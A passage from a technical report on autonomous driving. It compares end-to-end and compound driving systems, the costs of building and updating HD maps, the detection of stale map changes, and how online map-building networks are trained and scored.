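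Explicit labels should help because "Is there a person on the road?" has one correct answer, while "What should the car do?" may have several. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore list maps, occupancy and object tracking among the extra training tasks that strengthen the signal. Their proof covers only a network with a single hidden layer, though they suspect that deeper networks fare worse. Their estimate of how much data is needed also depends heavily on the assumed exponent. If loss falls as the inverse 0.1 power of the amount of data, cutting it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes about 10¹³ times as much, which is still impossible to collect.

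These arguments are clearer for using explicit representations in training than in the finished car. A network can learn to output objects as a side task and still use its embeddings to steer. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz guessed in 2024 that Tesla did something like this, and Elluswamy's account supports their guess. Mobileye's latest remedy, a software agent called Meteor, also works during training. It examines a network's failures, describes a class of them in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and finds or generates more examples. The network then trains on the class where it does worst. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that Sutton's lesson "isn't wrong" and that end-to-end learning can work, a milder position than they took in 2023.

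Mobileye's 2023 argument about control does require explicit quantities in the car. On a residential street lined with parked vehicles, driving slower leaves more time to react if a child runs out, but holds up traffic. Mobileye argues that society should have a say in that choice through regulation. A regulator can set a speed for a given gap to the parked cars, and an engineer can change it without retraining a network. In an end-to-end system, the choice is spread across the network and the recordings it learned from. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that Tesla had to remove rolling stops at stop signs from its training data so that the network wouldn't copy them. They suspect that mistakes in selecting data this way are harder to find than mistakes in driving code.

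### How far apart the companies are

The rival designs may be more alike than their makers suggest. In TWIML AI's podcast interview *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov* (2025), Waymo's Anguelov treated "end-to-end" as the name of a training method, which Waymo shares with its rivals. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, compared diagrams of Waymo's, Tesla's and Wayve's systems and concluded that Waymo's would look much like the other two without its sensor fusion encoder. He suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modules in their systems because investors like the idea of a radical break. Lee worked from interviews, papers and simplified diagrams, so he could compare the outlines of the systems but not how they behave.

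In his comparison, Waymo and Tesla still differ in two ways. Waymo uses HD maps and Tesla doesn't. Waymo's decoder also receives objects as part of its input, whereas Tesla can detach its object outputs when the car is driving.

General Motors describes the middle position most explicitly. In *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), the company's planner receives decoded tracks and a map as well as embeddings, and hand-written limits are then applied to the trajectory. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, considers limits alone inadequate for a purely end-to-end network, because they may block a bad path but engineers still can't easily tell why the network proposed it.

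A planner with both inputs only partly solves that problem, because its decision may have depended on an embedding that nobody can read instead of on a correct box. Yoshida describes a similar difficulty at the supplier Bosch, which keeps separate perception, fusion and planning blocks but adapts the interfaces between them during training. When someone at a conference in Vienna asked how interpretable those interfaces were, Bosch's technology chief had no clear answer.

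All of these companies have a commercial interest in the positions they take. Waymo has spent years collecting maps and driverless miles, and Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with that head start. Mobileye supplies chips and driver-assistance software. According to Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), its system also includes REM, a map built from crowdsourced data, so the company supplies the kind of map it argues is useful. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Mobileye announced plans for its own American robotaxi service in 2027, while its partner's public tests in Hamburg still used safety drivers. Mobileye's best evidence that a compound system can be safe enough is therefore Waymo's record. Tesla and Wayve gain if carmakers and investors believe that maps and hand-designed interfaces are expensive and outdated.

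The two sides part on these factual questions:

- How much does a stored HD map still add once a car can map the road from its sensors, and is that worth the cost of keeping it current?
- How often do objects outside the taxonomy cause failures, and can a car avoid them without naming them?
- How much useful information does a tracked-object list leave out, and do embeddings beside it recover the loss?
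- Do planners with explicit inputs drive better in closed-loop tests, and does any advantage shrink as training data grows?
- Do safety checks based on explicit objects catch the driving network's mistakes, or do they fail in the same scenes?
- Can more data alone bring the failure rate of an end-to-end system down to what a driverless car needs?

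## Building an HD map and keeping it current

A company that relies on an HD map pays once to make it, then keeps paying to find where streets have changed for as long as its cars use the map. The ongoing cost depends on how often streets change and how reliably software can detect the changes. Much of the public evidence on both comes from a single dataset that cars from Argo AI collected in 2020 and 2021, before the self-driving company closed.

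### From survey drive to release

A traditional survey vehicle carries lidar, cameras facing in every direction, motion sensors and a high-precision satellite receiver. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*, consider such vehicles the best way to collect map data, but they are so expensive that companies can run only small fleets and rarely return to the same street. The industry usually expects an accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres, although Wijaya and colleagues know of no official international document that requires it. Waymo's staff collect data in a new area by manually driving lidar-equipped cars, according to Zhu and colleagues.

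One pass along a street is rarely enough, because parked lorries hide parts of the kerb and satellite positioning drifts between tall buildings. Software aligns several passes by finding features that appear in all of them, such as poles and lane edges, and shifting each pass until they line up. It can then average the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose one pass places a stop line 42.3 metres from a pole, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and another places it at 42.0 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. Weighting each measurement by the inverse square of its error gives the second nine times the weight of the first and puts the stop line 42.03 metres from the pole.

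Averaging a line's measured position over several passes goes wrong if a road crew repaints the line three metres further back between passes. The average then falls between the old line and the new one, where there has never been any paint. The software therefore has to check whether two measurements belong to the same line before combining them, so it needs some form of change detection even while making the first map.

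The next step is to add the lanes and crossings. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, does this. Amap starts with rough lane lines from crowdsourced data, where some lines are missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. Later stages connect the lines, correct their shapes and add attributes, such as whether a car may drive on the area beside a line.

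Amap's junctions are slow to draw by hand because they come in more than 400 layouts, and the links through them depend on turning restrictions, road classes and the company's own rules. Amap's software extends each incoming road into the junction and marks up to 20 points where the extensions meet. A neural network then predicts which points to connect. In four cities excluded from its training data, the network reproduced every link correctly at 98.1% of junctions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, did so at 52% with a few worked examples in its prompt.

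Someone also has to link signals, stop lines and signs to the lanes they govern. Zhu and colleagues describe how Lanelet2, an open map format, stores objects that a camera can detect in a physical layer and connects them to lanes and traffic rules in a relational layer. Two lamps may hang side by side, one for the lane going straight on and one for the turning lane. If the map links each lamp to the wrong lane, the car can read both colours correctly and still drive through a red light.

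Until recently, people at Amap checked every result of these drawing tasks. They now review 7% of junctions, 6% of the places where lanes merge or split, and 3% of drivable areas, plus random samples of about 200 a week and 500 a month for each task. In the latest two months, 98.4% of the sampled junctions were correct. Amap has 2.31 million junctions and updates about a tenth of its network each year, so a 1.6% error rate would mean roughly 3,800 wrong junctions a year, unless later checks catch them. The score for merges is also 98.4%, but it is based only on false merges, and the software missed 4.4% of real merges in the offline test.

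Finally, the company sends the map to its cars, usually in tiles so that each car can download only the parts that have changed. The files can be small. *RoadMap* (2021) describes a map of road markings that takes up 36 kilobytes per kilometre and is accurate enough for a car to find its position.

### Costs and update intervals

Ning and colleagues give unusually detailed costs. By hand, making the links through one junction costs about 25 yuan, detecting merges and splits about 10 yuan per kilometre, and marking drivable areas about 12. They estimate that doing all three by hand would cost Amap 41.0 million yuan a year, and that automation has cut this to 1.94 million. Amap sells maps and has an interest in showing that they are cheap to maintain. The figures also cover only these three desk tasks, not the survey vehicles, the crowdsourced data or the drawing of the original lane lines.

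In 2022, Qiu reported in *High-Precision Maps*, on the Chinese trade site 42HOW, that the supplier NavInfo had about 80 survey vehicles. A vehicle cost from several hundred thousand to over a million (presumably yuan) and collected perhaps 100 kilometres of usable data a day. At that rate, 80 vehicles could cover 300,000 kilometres, about the size of a large supplier's map, in under six weeks. Yet the main suppliers updated their maps only once a quarter, so slower city driving and office work probably took up much of the time. *End-to-end autonomous driving map generation*, a survey by Xia, Yang and Yang from Tsinghua University and Baidu, also attributes the long update cycles to specialist surveying and manual annotation.

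Update intervals in China have since become much shorter. Baidu's developers report in *LDMapNet-U* (2025) that their software has updated lane-level maps weekly since April 2024. The size of Baidu's map in the table comes from an industry news report, *Baidu Maps' LD data featured in Leapmotor's LEAP 3.5 technology architecture* (Gabriella, 2025).

| Map | Date | Update interval | Coverage | Published by |
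|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Chinese suppliers | 2022 | Quarterly | Over 300,000 km for the larger ones | Qiu, a trade journalist |
| Baidu, lane-level data | From April 2024 | Weekly, previously quarterly | 3.6 million km in over 360 cities | Baidu, which sells the map |
| Amap | November 2026 | Hourly, previously weekly | 16 million km in over 360 cities | Amap, which sells the map |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Amap's total includes roads for which it may have only an ordinary navigation map. The update interval measures how often a company can publish changes, but the company may take much longer to learn of them. If no suitable car has driven down a street since March, an hourly update in June will still show the street as it was in March.

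None of these companies' figures include the time needed to map a new city, but Qiu's driving rate gives a rough lower bound. At 100 kilometres a day each, ten survey vehicles would take five days to cover a city's 5,000 kilometres of streets once, and several passes through city traffic could take some weeks. The company would still have to draw and check the map and test its cars there.

### Ordinary cars as surveyors

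The cheaper alternative is to collect data from cars already on the road, as Mobileye does for its REM map. A large fleet passes a busy street many times a day, whereas a survey vehicle may return once a quarter. The drawback is lower precision. Zhu and colleagues describe one crowdsourced system with cheap sensors that had an average error below 20 centimetres, but others that relied on satellite positions or smartphones had errors of two or three metres.

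In *Incremental Crowd-Source Data Fusion and Map Update Method Based on Driving Data*, Hu, Wu and colleagues tested the cheap end of this range in Shanghai. They recorded 80 kilometres of driving with phones and located traffic signs in the images. Even after combining several drives and correcting the positions of new signs against known ones, they had an average error of 3.69 metres, more than the width of a lane. That may be enough to report a changed speed limit, but it is too inaccurate for placing a lane edge. One analysis that Wijaya and colleagues cite puts the minimum accuracy for a static map at 32 centimetres.

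Choosing good recordings can improve a map more than adding extra ones. *CleanMAP* describes a method that scores each car's data by how clearly the lanes are visible and combines only the best local maps. Combining the top three local maps gave an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.37 for the baseline.

The law can also limit crowdsourcing. China reserves surveying for licensed companies, and Qiu reported that private cars recording precise coordinates risked breaking the rules, so suppliers had not adopted crowdsourcing on a large scale. At least one licensed company, Amap, now begins its process with crowdsourced data.

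### How often the street changes

Lambert and Hays (2021) searched thousands of hours of driving by Argo's fleet for *Trust, but Verify*, their study of stale maps. The driving was recorded between May 2020 and March 2021, and Argo funded the work. Their dataset has 1,043 logs from six American cities, averaging 54 seconds each, and more than 200 of them show a street that no longer matched the car's map. Three groups of reviewers in turn identified, confirmed and described each change.

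To measure how often streets change, Lambert and Hays divided each city into tiles of 30 by 30 metres and looked at five months of driving. They counted permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings on surface streets, in tiles that the fleet had visited at least five times:

| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 in five months |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
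| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

At that pace, about 1.6% of Pittsburgh's tiles would change in a year. Harsh winters, which wear away paint and asphalt, may explain part of the tenfold gap between Pittsburgh and Palo Alto, but they can't explain Miami's rate. An upkeep budget based on one city could therefore be badly wrong for another.

A car's chance of meeting a change on any given tile is much lower than the rates in the table. Across the cities, Lambert and Hays put it at one in 18,124. At 30 metres a tile, that is roughly one changed tile every 540 kilometres, so a robotaxi covering 300 kilometres a day would meet one about every two days. The chance is lower because a fleet enters the same tiles repeatedly, and most visits probably come before the change or after someone has corrected the map. If a company corrected its map more slowly, its cars would meet outdated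 tiles more often.

These numbers leave out much of what drivers would call a change to the road. Lambert and Hays did not count signs, traffic lights, or lanes closed by cones or barriers. Such closures are far more common in cities than permanent changes, but Lambert and Hays argue that the car should detect cones and barriers itself. Wijaya and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts map information by how quickly it changes. Lanes and traffic rules belong to a layer that changes over days or longer, while roadworks and lane closures can change within hours. Even an hourly update could miss a lane closure that lasts from nine until noon, unless the first car to encounter it reports it.

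### Detecting a change without too many false alarms

The car can compare its stored map with a camera image of the same place. Lambert and Hays's most accurate approach draws the map as it should look from the front camera. A neural network takes this drawing, the camera image, and the output of a second network that labels road, markings and crossings in the image, and predicts whether the map and the street disagree.

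Real changes were too scarce for training, so Lambert and Hays wrote scripts that introduced errors into correct maps. The scripts added or deleted crossings, deleted lane markings or changed their colour or dash pattern, and added bicycle lanes. The main model averaged 84% accuracy on new examples of these synthetic changes. Its accuracy on real changes was 72%, the average of 67% for changed views and 78% for unchanged ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

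Another experiment shows why the synthetic score is misleading. A network that received the map but no camera data also scored 84% on synthetic changes. It could not have compared the map with the street, so it must have recognised signs of tampering in the map itself. On real changes it scored 54%. Scores on real changes may also be inflated, because Argo's staff chose test scenes with unambiguous changes. Lambert and Hays concluded that such a model was still far from accurate enough for use in a car.

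The rarity of changes makes 72% even less useful than it sounds. Suppose the rates for single views also applied to tiles, and let p be the chance that a tile has changed, 5.5 in 100,000. Then:

False alarms per true alarm = 0.22 × (1 − p) / (0.67 × p) ≈ 6,000

A car that enters 18,124 tiles encounters about one that has changed and has a two-thirds chance of flagging it. It also flags about 4,000 unchanged tiles, or one every 136 metres, which gives about 6,000 false alarms per true one. These figures are only illustrative, because the study scored frames rather than tiles and a car records many frames of each tile, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate so large an imbalance. Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to which model is better for the job. Lambert and Hays's best variant, with an average of 73%, caught more changes (72%) but flagged 26% of unchanged views, which gives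 about 6,500 false alarms per true one by the same calculation.

Pooling many passes helps because every car encounters a real change, while many errors occur by chance. For example, a company might investigate a tile only if at least 18 of 30 passing cars flag it. If the errors were independent, this rule would catch 84% of changes and wrongly flag only about 8 in a million unchanged tiles. At the same base rate, there would be about one false alarm for every six true ones.

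The errors won't all be independent. A badly worn crossing, or a tree that casts striped shadows every afternoon, can cause the same error in every car that uses the same network. If just one unchanged tile in 1,000 caused such shared errors, the company would again get more than 20 false alarms for every true one, however many cars it pooled.

Measured results show a similar limit. Zhu and colleagues report on a system by Pannen and colleagues that pooled evidence from several cars. In 300 passes through seven construction sites, it caught 98.7% of changes but also raised false alarms in 18.8% of unchanged places. At Lambert and Hays's base rate, that would mean about 3,500 false alarms for each true one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more changes.

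Combining frames from a single pass also helps, though the frames share the same light and weather. *Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at Baidu that detects when traffic signals have been added, removed or moved, and also catches mistakes people made when drawing the map. On 44 video clips of real changes, it identified the right kind of change 72.5% of the time from single frames and 81.0% when it combined frames over time. An ordinary object detector followed by a comparison with the map was right 55.8% of the time.

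### Confirming a change and patching the map

Because one alarm is such weak evidence, a sensible update system responds by collecting more data. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), which is connected with the carmaker Renault, describes such a system. Cars compare the traffic signs they detect with their onboard map. When one reports a difference, the server sends every car that enters that map tile a "job request" to upload what it detects. The server combines the reports and estimates the quality of the revised tile. Once the quality is high enough, it sends the new tile to all cars and ends the request.

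To find out how many cars this takes, Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated a fleet on a real 1.2-kilometre stretch of city road with 33 signs. The simulated cameras missed about 10% of signs and had position errors of a few metres. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and invented signs, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to 0.95 with more than 25. After about 30 passes the number of errors levelled off, though positions kept improving slightly. Several signs often share a pole, so when the server grouped reports by location alone, it merged different signs and found only 64% of them. Sorting the reports by type of sign first raised this to 88%.

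The time needed to collect 30 passes depends on how much traffic a street carries. If one vehicle in 1,000 can send reports, a main road with 10,000 vehicles a day would collect 30 passes in three days, but a side street with 300 vehicles a day would need 100 days. Crowdsourcing therefore leaves the map of quiet streets out of date for longer than that of busy ones. A company can send a survey vehicle to a quiet street, but it first needs some sign that the street may have changed.

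The server also has to store a suspected change while it gathers more evidence. Hu and colleagues put new signs in a separate "change layer" between the raw detections and the HD map. A second report of the same sign strengthens the existing entry instead of creating another sign a few metres away. In the *RoadMap* system, by contrast, repainted lane lines gradually replaced the old ones as new data arrived. This is simple, but the map can temporarily contain parts of both layouts.

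Detecting a change is also not enough to update the map. *SceneEdited* (2025) points out that an image can show that a building has gone but may not give the precise geometry needed to correct the map's point cloud. Similarly, if a crew adds a turning lane, someone has to draw its edges, work out which signal applies, and connect it to the lanes before and after it so that the planner doesn't receive a disconnected lane.

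### Newer methods on the same changes

Lambert and Hays's data recorded that a street had changed but not what the corrected map should look like. In *ArgoTweak* (2025), Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt drew corrected maps for the real changes, with support from the truck maker TRATON. For training, they made stale maps by hand instead of using scripts, so that the alterations were consistent with one another, as they are on a real road. For example, an extra lane also alters the markings and connections around it.

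Training on the hand-made maps greatly reduced the gap between accuracy on artificial and real tests. A network trained on scripted changes lost 36.0 percentage points of accuracy when tested on real ones, while a network trained on the hand-made maps lost 3.5. The second network's accuracy on real changes was still modest, and not close to what a fleet would need. The version that also predicted the type of change recognised whether a scene contained any change 71.5% of the time, about the same as Lambert and Hays's 72%, although the two tests differ too much for a strict comparison.

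Wild and colleagues also measured how well a network could draw the current map from camera images and an old map. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when lanes and crossings are complete and in the right place. Adding the old map raised the score from 39.4 to 77.7. Most of the road in any scene hasn't changed, so a network can score well by copying the old map, which makes the gain weaker evidence for keeping stored maps than it seems. The version that predicted types of change scored 78.5 on unchanged elements but only 14.0 on changed ones.

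In *RTMap* (2025), Du, Yang and colleagues at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, tried to build and update the map with a single system. Their network locates the car on the stored map, draws the current road, and identifies which stored elements are out of date. A server then combines the results of several passes, weighting each point by its estimated precision. On straight roads, the map's score rose from 45.6 after two rounds to 57.6 after three, while the best single-pass method scored 39.9. The test covered only 15 groups of overlapping drives, but it supports the idea that repeated passes make up for cheap sensors.

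Their change detection was much weaker. On real crossings that had appeared or disappeared, Du and colleagues detected 48.9% of changes and correctly identified 66.0% of unchanged views. Their average of 57.4% beat the 54.1% they got with Lambert and Hays's method on the same test, but neither is far above chance. Amap's recent success doesn't contradict these results, because Ning and colleagues start with lane lines that another process supplies, and their network infers what those lines mean. Their 98% scores are therefore little evidence of how quickly Amap notices that a line has moved.

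### Driving on a stale map

The effect of a stale map on the car depends on how the planner uses it. Lambert and Hays describe one use, restricting the car to a set of legal "rails", and warn that treating the map as fact (a "hard prior") can lead to confident but incorrect assumptions.

Suppose a crew rebuilds the junction from the earlier example, turning the car's lane into a right-turn lane, moving the stop line back to make room for waiting cyclists, and putting the traffic light on a new pole. A planner that treats the old map as correct will go straight on from the turning lane. If it has to stop, it will stop at the old line, where cyclists now wait.

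An outdated map can also cause errors in parts of the system that seem to rely on sensors. Autoware looks for a traffic light only where the map places it, so it could miss a light that has been moved to a new pole, even with a clear view of it. It predicts that other cars will follow the stored lanes, so it would expect them to drive as they did before the road changed. A safety check that rejects paths across an uncrossable boundary could block the correct path if that boundary exists only in the old map.

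Stale map elements also make localisation less accurate. When Du and colleagues' system used only the stored elements it judged to be current, instead of all of them, its average sideways error fell from 16 to 13 centimetres. That is a small gain, but a moved line could matter more in streets with few other landmarks.

A planner that treats the map as a prior can overrule it, but it has to decide when. This is hard because changes are rare. Before the car observes the road, the chance that a given tile has changed is about 1 in 18,000. An alarm from Lambert and Hays's main model would raise this only to about 1 in 6,000, so a car that weighed the evidence correctly would keep relying on the map.

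Stronger evidence can justify slowing the car even when it doesn't justify changing the map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crossing detector finds 90% of real crossings and falsely reports one on 1 tile in 10,000. If new crossings are as common as changes in general, a crossing reported where the map has none has about a one in three chance of being real. That chance is too low to justify redrawing the map, but the car should slow down, because slowing for a crossing that isn't there delays the trip by a few seconds, while ignoring a real one could kill someone. The planner's threshold for caution should therefore be lower than the mapping team's threshold for an update.

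Some carmakers have used a simpler rule. Qiu reported that many of their systems use the sensor data instead of the map whenever the two conflict. This protects the car from an outdated map, but it also discards a correct one when snow or a lorry hides the road.

A learned planner might find a better balance, but treating the map as a prior doesn't guarantee it. The network in *ArgoTweak* could depart from its old map and still drew changed elements badly. Wild and colleagues found that its behaviour also depended on the kind of map errors used in training. Networks trained on maps with random noise made only small corrections to the geometry, while those trained on scripted edits mainly corrected lane markings. Only the network trained on realistic changes redrew complicated alterations, but it was less stable where the road hadn't changed.

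## Mapping the road while driving

A stored map can be months out of date. Online mapping instead uses a neural network to draw a new map from the car's sensor data several times a second during the drive, so a repainted line can appear as soon as the cameras pick it up. But the network has to work on streets that were not in its training data, and it gets no direct evidence of anything the sensors can't detect.

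### From camera images to lane lines

Research systems usually draw only lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The standard map covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide with the car in the middle, so it reaches 30 metres ahead. At the junction from the earlier example, the stop line is 42 metres ahead, outside the map. Most of these networks wouldn't draw the stop line even if it were closer.

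The network first converts each camera image into features, lists of numbers that describe small patches of the image. It then transfers the features to a top-down grid of the ground around the car. This is hard because a patch shows the direction of an object but not its distance. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the solutions into "pulling" and "pushing" methods. Pulling methods start from a grid cell, work out where that piece of ground would appear in the image, and fetch the features from there. Pushing methods start from the image, estimate how far away each patch is, and place its features in the grid accordingly. For example, if a patch of white paint has a 70% chance of being 20 metres away and a 30% chance of being 22 metres away, the cell at 20 metres gets the larger share of its features.

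A decoder turns the grid into lines. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard design, in which the decoder has a fixed number of slots for possible lines. Each slot consists of 20 "queries", one for each point on the line. The queries collect information from the grid, and the network outputs a category and 20 pairs of coordinates for each slot. If there is no line to draw, the category is "background". The points are in order, so other software can join them up directly.

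During training, the Hungarian algorithm matches predictions to true lines by finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total error. Training then corrects each paired prediction's category and coordinates to fit its true line. If two predictions lie along the same kerb, only one can be paired with it, and training pushes the other towards the category "background".

The true lines used as training labels come from an HD map. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) points out that recordings can serve as training data where such a map covers the road, but that an error in the car's estimated position distorts the labels.

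### From HDMapNet to MapLightning

*PredMapNet* (2026) credits HDMapNet with starting this line of work. HDMapNet labelled the cells of the top-down grid, then used separate post-processing to turn them into lines. According to *GSMap* (2026), grid methods recover local shapes well but don't represent how the pieces of a road connect. VectorMapNet removed the post-processing by generating each line directly, point by point.

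MapTR predicts all the points at once, which is much faster. It also accepts any order of points that describes the same shape, since a divider can start at either end and the outline of a crossing at any corner. Its successor, MapTRv2, uses less memory and adds training tasks, such as estimating depth. StreamMapNet and MapTracker also use earlier frames, so a divider that was visible a second ago can stay on the map when a lorry hides it.

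One of the best recent systems, *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), replaces a grid of 20,000 cells with 1,200 learned vectors. The team found that map lines occupy only 4.27% of the area in the nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, so most grid cells describe places with nothing to draw. The network also learns how images relate to the road entirely from data, without using the cameras' positions or angles. It therefore contains less hand-designed geometry, but it still outputs an explicit list of lines.

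MapLightning doesn't use recorded camera positions, which Zheng and colleagues present as protection against badly calibrated cameras. When they added errors to those positions, the score of a grid-based method fell from 26.7 to as low as 7.5, while MapLightning's stayed the same. It had to, because none of MapLightning's inputs had changed. The test doesn't cover a real camera being knocked out of place, which would change the images themselves.

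### How researchers score a predicted map

The usual score starts from the Chamfer distance between a predicted line and a true one. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, define it as the sum of two averages:

Chamfer distance = average distance from each predicted point to the nearest true point + average distance from each true point to the nearest predicted point

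If a predicted lane divider lies 0.3 metres too far left along its whole length, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 metres. Researchers count a prediction as correct if its distance is below a threshold, and they use thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

Suppose a scene has two dividers and the network predicts three:

| Prediction | Confidence | Chamfer distance | Correct at 0.5 m | Correct at 1.0 m | Correct at 1.5 m |
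|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | 2.0 m | No | No | No |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Average precision is calculated by going down the list of predictions in order of confidence and recording the share that are correct so far each time another true line is found. At 1.0 metre, A matches half of the dividers with a precision of 100%. C matches the other half, when two of the three predictions so far are correct. The average precision is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83, and it is the same at 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres only C, the third prediction, is correct, which gives 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17. The mean over the three thresholds is 0.61, which papers usually write as 61. Averaging over dividers, boundaries and crossings then gives the mean average precision (mAP).

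The score is fairly lenient. At the loosest threshold, a line that is 0.7 metres out of place still counts as correct, even though that error is more than twice the 32-centimetre limit for stored maps mentioned earlier. Only the 0.5-metre threshold, which allows a sideways shift of 25 centimetres, is strict enough to meet that limit. The score also doesn't measure whether the network correctly identifies which lane leads into which.

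### Tests on streets the network already knew

For several years, the published scores were much too high. Dataset designers had separated training and test recordings by time, which works for detecting cars because the same car is rarely in the same place later, but lanes don't move. Lilja and colleagues found that about 80% of the validation samples in nuScenes, and 45% of those in Argoverse 2, were within 5 metres of a training sample. A network could score well by recognising a building and recalling the lanes beside it.

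Lilja and colleagues re-split nuScenes and Argoverse 2 so that the training and test streets hardly overlapped. The mAP of MapTRv2 fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. They also found direct signs of memorisation. When trained on the original split, MapTR drew a side branch that no camera could see, but it missed the branch when trained on other streets.

Zheng and colleagues later retrained several methods on the new division. Their figures for the original division mostly come from the papers that introduced each method, so these figures differ somewhat from Lilja and colleagues' results.

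| Method | nuScenes, original test | nuScenes, new streets | Argoverse 2, original test | Argoverse 2, new streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 32.7 |
| MapTR | 50.3 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

Mapping models have improved on new streets, but from a much lower starting point than the original tests suggested. Some apparent advances nearly disappear there. MapTracker's lead over MapTRv2, for example, shrinks from almost 15 points on the original nuScenes test to less than one on new streets.

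Results on new streets also depend on which streets researchers hold out. Another common division, introduced with StreamMapNet, leaves a 2.1% overlap between training and test streets instead of 0.9%. MapLightning scores 45.8 on that division, ten points more than in the table. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same division.

More varied training data probably helps. The nuScenes recordings cover about 5 square kilometres and Argoverse 2 about 17, spread over six cities, and scores fall much less on Argoverse 2. But when Lilja and colleagues used four times as many nuScenes frames from the same streets, MapTRv2 gained up to 24.9 points on the original test and at most 0.7 on new streets. The public scores are good evidence that a small, dense dataset isn't enough, but they are weak evidence against online mapping in commercial cars, because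 a carmaker with recordings from thousands of towns may do much better than any of these networks.

### What the sensors can't supply

When parked vans hide a kerb, even a perfect network can only estimate where it is. Gu and colleagues modified several mapping networks to output an uncertainty for each map point. The uncertainty was higher where parked vehicles blocked the view, and it generally increased with distance from the car. For pedestrian crossings, it was also higher at night.

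Range is a related problem. A car at 50 km/h covers the 30 metres ahead in just over two seconds. Gomez, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) consider the range of such maps too short for safe planning. In *Generation of Vectorized Maps Beyond Vehicle View*, they trained a network to continue the map past the visible area. The continuation is plausible, which may be enough for choosing a speed on an ordinary road. But two junctions can look the same from 50 metres away and have different turning lanes, so a plausible map can still put the car in the wrong lane.

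Lane connections are hard to observe even at close range, since some, like lane 205 at the earlier junction, have no markings. Some networks can learn to predict lane centrelines, as MapTRv2 does with an optional setting. Legal rules are even harder to observe, because a speed limit may depend on a sign the car passed before turning a corner, or on a national default that has no sign. Unlike Autoware's vector map, the three-class maps in these tests contain no speed limits, rights of way or links between signals and lanes.

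### Stored maps as a second source

Stored information can fill some of these gaps without replacing the sensors. *Unified Map Prior Encoder for Mapping and Planning* (2026) lists several sources that researchers have combined with online mapping, including HD maps, ordinary navigation maps and satellite images. These sources must all be aligned with what the sensors detect.

Sun and colleagues tested how much an imperfect HD map helps. They converted each stored line into queries, so that the decoder started with the old line and could correct it. To imitate an outdated map, they deleted half of the dividers and crossings, added some false crossings and slightly warped the rest. On nuScenes, MapTRv2 scored about 61 without a map and 85.9 with the outdated one. The outdated map without sensor data scored 73.3, so the network was combining the two sources. Even when they moved every map point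 at random, typically by several metres, the score rose from about 61 to 70.9.

These gains probably overstate the benefit on a street that has really changed. The "outdated" map still contained the road boundaries, and the network scored 99.1 on them. The test also used the original nuScenes split and scripted changes, which were a poor substitute for real ones in the *ArgoTweak* experiments.

A network may also fail to use a good map. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the stored map contained only the road boundaries, all correct. The network used them reliably only when the training program matched each stored line to the corresponding true line in advance. Without this matching, the average score fell from 76.2 to 64.5.

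Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *D2HDMap*, warn of the opposite problem, a network that copies the stored map instead of looking at the road. Their alternative, developed at Nissan, stores only "drivelines", the paths that vehicles follow along each lane. Drivelines suggest where the dividers and kerbs should be, but the network still has to find them in the images. Shon and colleagues trained networks with different stored maps and then tested each one with and without its map, on new streets in nuScenes:

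| Stored map used in training | Score with the map | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| HD map | 80.7 | 38.4 |
| HD map and drivelines | 87.6 | 39.1 |
| Drivelines only | 44.8 | 37.8 |

Shon and colleagues attribute the fall from 80.7 to 38.4 to copying, because the HD map contained the very lines that the network had to predict. That seems right, but copying did not make the network worse at predicting the lines on its own. Without a map, all three networks score about the same, with the one trained with drivelines alone slightly behind. The danger is a wrong map, which Shon and colleagues didn't test. Wild and colleagues did, and got the poor results on changed elements described earlier.

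Drivelines don't help with crossings, where the score was 22.4 with them and 22.9 without. They are also useful only if the car's position is known accurately. With a typical position error of half a metre, the overall score fell from 44.8 to 38.8, and with an error of one metre it fell to 36.0, below the score without any stored map. The error also disturbed the network's record of earlier frames, so misplaced drivelines may not account for the whole loss.

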